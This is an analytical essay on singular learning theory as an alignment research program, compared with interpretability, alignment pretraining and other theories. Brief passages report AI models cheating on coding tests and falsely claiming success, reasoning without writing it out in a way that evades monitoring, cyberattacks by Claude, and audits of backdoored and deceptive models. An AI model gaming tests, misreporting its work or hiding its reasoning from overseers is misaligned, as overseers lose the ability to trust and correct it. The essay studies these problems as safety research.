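An AI system can produce far more research than people can read, so Resolution needs easy ways to discard bad work. In its founding announcement, Resolution claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Irving argues that bad theoretical work is easier to discard because a computer can check a proof. AI models are also better at tasks with checkable answers, so they should improve faster at proving theorems than at judging whether an experiment means anything.

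The announcement also argues that theory and experiment work better together, since each can catch false progress that the other misses. Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI-generated ideas are sound, and a check passes 90% of sound ideas and 10% of unsound ones. After one check, 9 sound ideas and 99 unsound ones remain, so about 8% are sound. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 8 sound ideas and 10 unsound ones, raising the share to 45%, but only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first.

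Irving also thinks theory can help researchers study future models before they exist. No present model is superintelligent, so experiments on even the largest ones may miss problems that appear later. But researchers can already write down a mathematical model of a superintelligent system and ask whether a training method would be safe for it. This helps less with SLT than with scalable oversight, because SLT's predictions depend on λ and on susceptibilities, which researchers can only measure in a particular network that already exists.

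### Formalizing resolution of singularities

In October 2026, Resolution reported that AI agents had formalized Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, on which much of SLT depends. The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The theorem guarantees that there are coordinates in which a complicated loss looks simple. For example, take K = u² + v², and substitute u = s and v = s·t. Then

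K = s²·(1 + t²)

The factor 1 + t² is never zero, so only s² affects how fast the low-loss volume shrinks. The change of coordinates also multiplies the area of a small patch in the new coordinates by |s|. If K behaves like s^a and the area factor like s^b, the volume with K below ε is proportional to ε^((b+1)/a). Here a = 2 and b = 1, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the correct value for a regular model with two parameters. This example hardly needs the method, but Hironaka's theorem guarantees that some sequence of such substitutions works for any analytic loss, so λ always exists and is rational.

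Clark (2026) describes the agents' process in *Import AI 478*. A researcher and the agents first wrote a short plan that people could follow and a 112-page plan that broke the existing proof into small steps. An orchestrator agent then assigned the steps to other agents, which worked out the mathematics, wrote the Lean code and checked that the project was on track. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 in tokens and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean.

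Resolution has since used the code to extend parts of SLT. An agent that proposes a new theorem about λ can now build on checked results, and Lean rejects the proof if a step is wrong. Resolution expects this to help it understand posterior sampling, which patterning depends on.

By then, formalization at this scale was no longer unusual. The mathematician Scott Armstrong wrote in *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026) that it had gone from possible to easy in six months. He and his collaborators had just formalized a well-known theorem about fluid flow in about 48 hours, and the result ran to 414,000 lines. The speed therefore reflects general progress in AI, which is equally available to SLT's rivals.

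On December 6, Bhatt and Kollár (2026), in *Resolutions*, posted a still larger proof, about 4.5 million lines of Lean from an anonymous sender. It proves resolution of singularities in positive and mixed characteristic, which involves number systems where adding 1 to itself enough times can give 0. This never happens in the real numbers, which SLT uses, so the proof does not change the theory. But it suggests that a shortage of proofs will not delay the program for long.

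### From a theorem to a trained network

A Lean proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that such a proof does not show that the statement means what its author thinks it means. The proof also cannot show that the assumptions hold for a real network.

Even with a formal proof that posterior samples give the right λ, SGLD might still sample incorrectly from a language model's posterior. SGD might also fail to reach a solution that the posterior provably favors.

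More mathematics could narrow these gaps. Hitchcock and Hoogland's open question of why samplers recover λ in deep linear networks is precise enough for AI systems to attempt now. The relation between sample size and training steps is harder, because someone must first choose which simplified version of SGD to study. If the simplification leaves out something important, the proof will be valid but useless. Resolution itself says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that present models lack the research judgment of the best people.

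Resolution aims to prove that certain training methods become safe in the limit of enough data and training, under stated assumptions, and then to move real training closer to those methods. It does not aim to prove that any neural network is safe. It calls its theories and proofs "toy" and predicts that experiments will always be able to add to the confidence a proof gives.

### Errors that nobody notices

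The strongest criticism of automated alignment research comes partly from Resolution's own founders. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a group that includes Pfau and Irving, argue that it could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Their concern is with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The program would have to get through several steps before it made a model safer, and the later ones are increasingly of this kind:

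| Step | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Prove a theorem about the posterior | Lean checks the proof |
| Show that a sampler draws from the posterior | Compare its estimates with known values, which exist only for simple networks |
| Show that training finds the solutions the posterior favors | Train many networks and count |
| Show that reweighted data corrects a known bias | Retrain the model and test it on new prompts |
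| Show that a superhuman model will stay honest after deployment | Nobody can safely find out by trying |

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find than human ones. If developers train research agents to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining errors will be those the reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes no person would, such as revealing a test to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Early 2026 models made cruder errors. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

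A second problem is that even sound papers may add little to one another's evidence if they share a doubtful assumption. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety are 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe is about 0.1%. If all ten rest on one doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper. The odds are then about 2 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe is about 33%.

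Many SLT results on language models already come from the same two-layer, 3-million-parameter model, and most SLT measurements rely on the same sampler, SGLD. A hundred more papers from AI agents using that model and sampler would add much less evidence than a hundred papers using different ones.

The evidence for easier problems is encouraging. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and includes a comparison with 28 human researchers. It cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended work that is hard to supervise. Style bias is also measurable, so an automated researcher using ordinary methods would be a good baseline to test patterning against.

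One of two possible remedies that Bowkis and colleagues name is to train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that they can't. Developers would then need to predict how a model generalizes, and the paper lists learning theory as one way to do so. SLT could therefore help to make automated research trustworthy. However, if AI agents did most of the work on SLT, developers would be relying on those agents to produce the theory that justified trusting them. Formal proofs would remove this circularity from the mathematics, but not from the judgment that the mathematics applies to the agents.

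### Combining SLT with scalable oversight

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which Resolution wants to combine with SLT. In debate, for example, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person judges. Proponents hope that a false argument will contain a flaw that the honest debater can point out. But in experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, a debater could make an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the flaw, and the judge had no reason to reject it. Irving says that nobody has a good solution to this problem of obfuscated arguments.

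Irving attributes the problem to uneven abilities, since a model may be good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence against it. Resolution hopes learning theory can show which of these abilities a model is likely to acquire. In principle, developers could then use patterning to choose data that teaches a model to find flaws as well as it constructs arguments. The judge's decisions would determine what to reward, and developers would use SLT to work out when in training, and through which data, the reward would have the most effect. In a small example of this approach, Lee and colleagues varied when in training repeated phrases were given extra weight.

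Learning theory could also help determine whether training reaches a good outcome. A proof that honesty is the best strategy in a debate is of little use if SGD settles on a dishonest strategy that is easier to learn. Existing theory does not cover this version of the shortcut problem. Elliott and colleagues' theorem on reinforcement learning concerns one agent in a fixed environment, but each debater's opponent changes during training.

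So far the combination is only a plan. A first test could use a simple debate game in which a dishonest strategy wins nearly as often as an honest one. Researchers would use λ to predict which strategy the models learn, then try to change the result by reweighting the data.

### Yudkowsky's objection

At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signaled strong disagreement.

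This objection applies beyond SLT. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, write that they expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present understanding or methods. A better theory of deep learning would improve that understanding, so the argument is not a reason to avoid working on one. But if Yudkowsky is right about institutions, pursuing several research programs at once would not be enough, even if the mathematics advanced much faster, because the same institutions would have to recognize a correct solution and use it under competitive pressure.

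Irving is optimistic about research but thinks AI development is moving too fast. Asked when the right time to slow down would be, he answered "now" and added that a careful analysis would probably put it in the past. He thinks agreement among fewer than ten people could bring about a slowdown, but doubts that the political will exists. A slowdown would also make it easier to use alignment methods that are safer but less efficient. His example is training algorithms that are two to ten times slower, which a company in a close race would be unlikely to adopt.

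## Expected value compared with interpretability and other theories of deep learning

If little time is left, it matters what else the people and money behind SLT could be doing. The value of giving the program one more dollar, or one more researcher, is roughly

(benefit of success) × (increase in the chance of success in time) − (expected harm)

The expected value of funding singular learning theory includes only benefits that other methods would not have achieved anyway. It also depends on how much additional funding would help, because a promising program that already has all the money it can use gains little from another dollar. The main harm to consider is that a better understanding of training could help companies build dangerous systems sooner.

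Nobody seems to have published numbers for these terms, and the funders have given only brief public reasons for their grants. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) lists two grants to Timaeus totaling $1,557,000. The stated reason is that using SLT to understand how models generalize "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment". Resolution's grant is much larger, but it also pays for other approaches, so it doesn't show how much its funder values SLT.

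### What success would add

In the AXRP interview, Murfet said that SLT's tools would have payoffs similar to those of interpretability research, and perhaps some of the same drawbacks. He also described a more distinctive payoff, which starts from Nate Soares's worry that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Some patterns, such as arithmetic, explain many things in the training data, so training may build them deeply into a network. The patterns that developers add to make a model safe explain much less and may end up shallower. When conditions change, the network might then lose its good behavior but keep its abilities.

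Murfet hopes that researchers can eventually use SLT to measure how well each learned structure would survive a change in the data. Developers could then check whether a model's honesty was deep or shallow before relying on it. In 2024 he called this a motivating story without much support. The experiments since then have not measured the depth of honesty or any similar property.

The rest of the benefit depends on how SLT compares with the alternatives. Mechanistic interpretability is another way to find out what a network has learned, and ordinary data selection is another way to change what it learns.

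### Mechanistic interpretability in 2026

Interpretability already has a role in AI companies' safety work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that companies look for misbehavior partly by reading a model's written reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that the team helps investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by Claude on real systems, where investigators want to know what drove the model's decisions.

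Google DeepMind's team had made the same shift a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well.

Two leading teams decided that complete reverse-engineering was not the best use of the next few years, and much of their reasoning applies equally to SLT's goal of reading algorithms from the loss landscape. But their shift also left fewer people working on the long-term problem, so an additional researcher may now contribute more.

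Meanwhile, the long-term problem began to look easier. Many researchers had thought that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons, which is called superposition. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If superposition is typical, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

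Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) is that researchers misread this evidence. On his account, the early image model had architectural faults, and weak tools made it look worse. With newer architectures but the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. For language models, he argues that about 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations count separately.

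Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, but researchers elsewhere have reached related conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still add the same thing for unrelated reasons. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" in text about the Gospel writer and also in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords.

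Even if every neuron is readable, a large model may use too many of them for anyone to follow. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off all but the most active neurons for each token. In one large model, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen parts of each layer raised the loss by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rose about twentyfold, so a full account of one prediction gets longer as models grow.

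If these findings hold in frontier models, SLT would be less useful for interpreting networks, because a researcher could inspect neurons directly instead of sampling a posterior and clustering tokens by their susceptibilities. SLT's proposals for choosing data would lose less of their value, since inspecting neurons would not explain why training produced them or show which data to change.

Neurons have also been used to find hidden behaviors in models, a kind of test that has not yet been applied to SLT. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studied models that researchers had fine-tuned to have backdoors, emergent misalignment and other hidden behaviors. Comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model helped an auditor find the hidden behavior. This is easier than finding deception that arose during ordinary training, when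 there is no clean original to compare with. The neurons also usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, though better than a keyword search.

Interpretability has negative results too. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the activity in its final layer, so researchers can divide it exactly into contributions from each earlier component. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared each component's contribution with how much altering that component's activity changed the score, using two reward models with 8 billion parameters and about 695 pairs of responses for each. Components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects on the score when altered. The average rank correlation was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other.

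Those contributions would therefore not have helped a developer decide which component to edit. One likely cause is redundancy. If a component contributes 3 points to a score of 5 but later components make up for its absence, removing it might lower the score by only half a point.

That result counts against one simple tool rather than the whole field, since SteerRM, which edits a reward model's internal features directly, did reduce style bias. The result doesn't favor SLT either, because Baker and colleagues had similar trouble when they compared a token's susceptibility with the effect of removing an attention head. Interpretability researchers do have an advantage, because they can check a guess within minutes by intervening on the network, whereas checking a prediction about training data usually means training again.

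### Choosing data without a theory

The strongest competitor to patterning may be writing good training data and testing the result. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model behaves worse if it is trained on a lot of text about AI systems behaving badly. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well or badly. These made up about 1% of the data.

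They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The synthetic documents covered situations like some of these scenarios but not others.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
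| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect persisted after further training. All the models went through the same safety and instruction training and were tested with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior. The model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Average performance on seven capability benchmarks fell by at most 4 percentage points.

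None of this required a posterior, a susceptibility or a learning coefficient. Finding a good time to intervene also took little searching. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so developers can try different versions on an existing model without restarting pretraining.

However, the study tests only what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose when one of two options is plainly the good one, which is narrower than alignment. A deceptive model would also choose that option. Resolution objects that the AI companies' methods can work without giving anyone a principled way to know when they will fail, and the same objection applies here.

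One result suggests a use for theory. After the later training stages, the model trained on text about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may more easily target bad behavior that a model learned early, but they did not establish the cause. A useful theory of how data shapes models ought to predict reversals like this one.

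Researchers could test SLT on this problem by using susceptibilities to choose which of the synthetic documents to add, then comparing the result with a random selection of the same size. The computation looks feasible. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on H100 GPUs, while the reward model's susceptibilities took about a tenth as many hours on faster GPUs. But Tice and colleagues generated almost 15 million documents, about 200 times the number of preference pairs in the reward model experiment, so the researchers would have to score a sample. If the selected documents did no better than random ones, the extra computation would have had no benefit.

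### Other theories of deep learning

Someone convinced that alignment needs a theory of training still has to choose one. UK AISI's research agenda, *Learning Theory*, includes SLT among many approaches, alongside work on optimizers, scaling laws and periods of training when a network is especially easy to influence. One of its open questions is whether learning coefficients can predict when a model's honesty changes. Some of Resolution's founders came from the institute, so the agenda is not a wholly independent opinion of SLT.

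Infinite-width theory has had the clearest practical success. It studies networks as their layers become infinitely wide, which often simplifies the mathematics. In one version, the network's internal features hardly change during training, so the theory leaves out most of what interpretability researchers want to explain. Other versions include feature learning, and one led to a method for transferring training settings from small models to large ones.

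The learning rate, η, is the simplest example of the idea. Adam, a common optimizer, changes each weight by about η at every step. In a layer with n inputs, these changes tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add up and shift the layer's output by about n·η. In a network 64 times as wide, the same η would shift the output 64 times as much, and training could break down. Dividing η by 64 for such layers keeps the shift the same. With this and a few similar corrections, the best settings for a small network are also close to the best for a large one. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues used the method to tune a language model with 6.7 billion parameters by experimenting on one with 40 million.

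SLT has produced nothing that developers use as routinely. The mean-field theory that Vaintrob prefers for modular addition also belongs to this family, which treats a large number of parameters as helpful rather than as a source of error. But a rule for choosing learning rates does little for alignment, and it is not obvious how the theory would distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one.

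Computational mechanics, which the research organization Simplex applies to neural networks, starts from the data. Suppose someone tosses a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. After three heads in a row, the probability that it has two heads is 8/9, and the probability that the next toss is heads is about 94%. After a single tail, those probabilities fall to 0 and 50%. Any network that predicts the tosses perfectly has to keep track of the changing probability that the coin has two heads, in some form. In 2024, Simplex's founders and their colleagues trained small transformers on more complicated processes and found that a linear map could recover the corresponding probabilities from the networks' internal activity.

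This approach connects data to internal structure, as SLT's proponents want, and lets researchers make a detailed prediction before looking inside the network. It needs no posterior sampling over weights. But researchers have to know the hidden process that generates the data, and nobody knows it for ordinary text. It is also harder to see how researchers could use the approach to choose between the two bracket rules, which make identical predictions on the training data.

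The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on heuristic arguments, which aim to estimate a model's behavior from its weights instead of from tests. One application is to failures too rare to find by testing, since the estimate would not depend on seeing a failure happen. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but the model would fail about ten times in ten billion uses.

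If this approach worked for large models, it would address deception more directly than SLT does, because it would apply to the finished model regardless of how it was trained. The evidence comes from small models. In 2024 experiments by ARC's Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, methods that extrapolated from a model's internal activity estimated the probability of rare outputs better than random testing did. Searching for inputs that cause those outputs, which is closer to ordinary testing, worked better still.

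Resolution acknowledges that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how deep learning works at frontier scale. That record is a reason for caution about whether SLT, computational mechanics or heuristic arguments will succeed in time.

### An extra dollar or researcher

Timaeus's first funding was $143,000 in August 2023, for a project planned to last six months, according to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where*. It received a $455,000 grant that autumn, and Coefficient Giving made two grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. The program might not have existed without the first funding, whereas a donation now would add to Resolution's $160 million.

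Money is less scarce in AI safety generally. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It reports more promising projects than people to work on them. Its *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) adds that millions of dollars go unspent for another year because there are too few staff to assess grants.

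A commenter on that post doubted this and named five organizations that could each make good use of an extra $10 million. The reply was that some groups want money from other funders, some could use more but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and others are waiting for a decision. A donor might therefore do more good by funding small, independent tests than by adding to Resolution's budget. One candidate is the comparison of patterning with damped influence functions. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) mentions a small budget for outside research, but a test funded by Resolution would be less independent.

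Experienced researchers are scarce, and the approaches compete for them. Resolution, ARC and Simplex are all growing, and all need theorists. Resolution pays well above nonprofit and academic norms, and it warns that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting people whom new organizations need as founders. It does not plan to train early-career researchers.

The value of adding a researcher also depends on their skills. In 2024, Murfet said that many more people with a machine learning background were interested in the program than people with the mathematics to extend the theory. AI agents have since become good at proofs, so another mathematician may add less than before. The program may benefit more from someone who can design a fair comparison with a simpler method and has no stake in the outcome.

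It is hard to say how much an extra researcher would raise the chance of success. Murfet argued that experiments yield insight roughly in proportion to the effort put into them, whereas one theoretical advance can suddenly explain many results. If so, slow progress is weaker evidence against a theory than against an experimental program. But the same argument could defend any theory, including one that never produces an advance.

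Some good examples support the argument that the approaches help each other. In the bracket-circuit test, interpretability supplied a known mechanism to compare with the geometry. Wang and colleagues used refined LLCs to find a circuit, which they then confirmed by intervention. Resolution reports that research on heuristic arguments has produced conjectures in complexity theory that specialists in other areas might be able to settle.

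Resolution uses such links to argue for putting many approaches in one organization. If separate groups shared ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrived in two and a half years, they would have about five exchanges. AI companies may also require strong security before they share their most advanced models, and a large organization can spread the cost of that security over all its projects. Both points support including SLT in a portfolio, but neither is specific to SLT or shows how large its share should be.

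### The risk of advancing capabilities

A theory of how to choose training data would help developers train whatever behavior or ability they wanted. Patterning works with any observable, so a company could replace the style-bias benchmark with a mathematics benchmark and look for data that raises the score. The most practical product of infinite-width theory was a cheaper way to train large models, which suggests that companies trying to build more capable models are likely to be the first to use a successful theory.

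Murfet's answer depends on whether AI progress needs new theory. If companies can reach dangerous capabilities with present methods, they will do so with or without SLT, so SLT does little additional harm. If progress stalls until someone understands learning better, SLT could help end the stall. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, added the question of whether alignment progress needs new theory, which gives four cases.

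| | Alignment needs theory | Alignment does not need theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities need theory** | Depends on which the theory advances faster | Theory is mostly harmful |
| **Capabilities do not need theory** | Theory is most valuable | Depends on which the theory advances faster |

Murfet placed the world in the lower left. He said that capabilities had advanced with "essentially no theory", while experimental work had not yet helped alignment tremendously. His claim about capabilities has held up well, as models have improved very quickly since 2024 without any help from SLT. Results on alignment pretraining have weakened his claim about experimental work, though they do not address the problem of deception.

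He also said that he and his colleagues favored research directions with a good balance between the two, but that he had no particularly systematic way to judge that balance. He would reconsider if progress in capabilities stalled and theory looked likely to restart it. Resolution publishes openly by default, after reviewing work for possible misuse. It could withhold a particular method, but it would be hard to keep a general understanding of training from being useful to everyone.

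Other approaches carry this risk as well as SLT. Interpretability can show developers why a model fails at a task, and companies already improve their models by trial and error with data. Alignment pretraining may carry the least risk, because its documents describe good conduct and training on them slightly lowered capability scores.

### Assumptions that favor each approach

Much of the disagreement about expected value comes down to which of these assumptions a person accepts.

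| Approach | Assumptions that favor it |
|---|---|
| SLT | Behavioral tests cannot tell safe solutions from dangerous ones, training follows the posterior closely enough, and posterior sampling gives useful guidance on data that simpler methods miss |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Neurons or features stay readable in frontier models, and people or AI agents can follow enough of them to notice a dangerous plan |
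| Alignment pretraining | Good behavior in situations that developers can describe carries over to those they cannot |
| Infinite-width theory | Large networks behave much like their infinite limit, and that limit distinguishes safe from unsafe solutions |
| Computational mechanics | Researchers can work out the hidden processes behind real training data, including those relevant to goals and deception |
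| Heuristic arguments | The worst failures are too rare for tests to find, but researchers can estimate their probability from the weights |

The ranking also depends on how much time is left before superintelligence. If it is a year away, methods that developers can use on present models, such as interpretability and alignment pretraining, have a large advantage. If it is five or ten years away, or if development slows down, researchers have time to test a theory and improve it after it fails a few tests.
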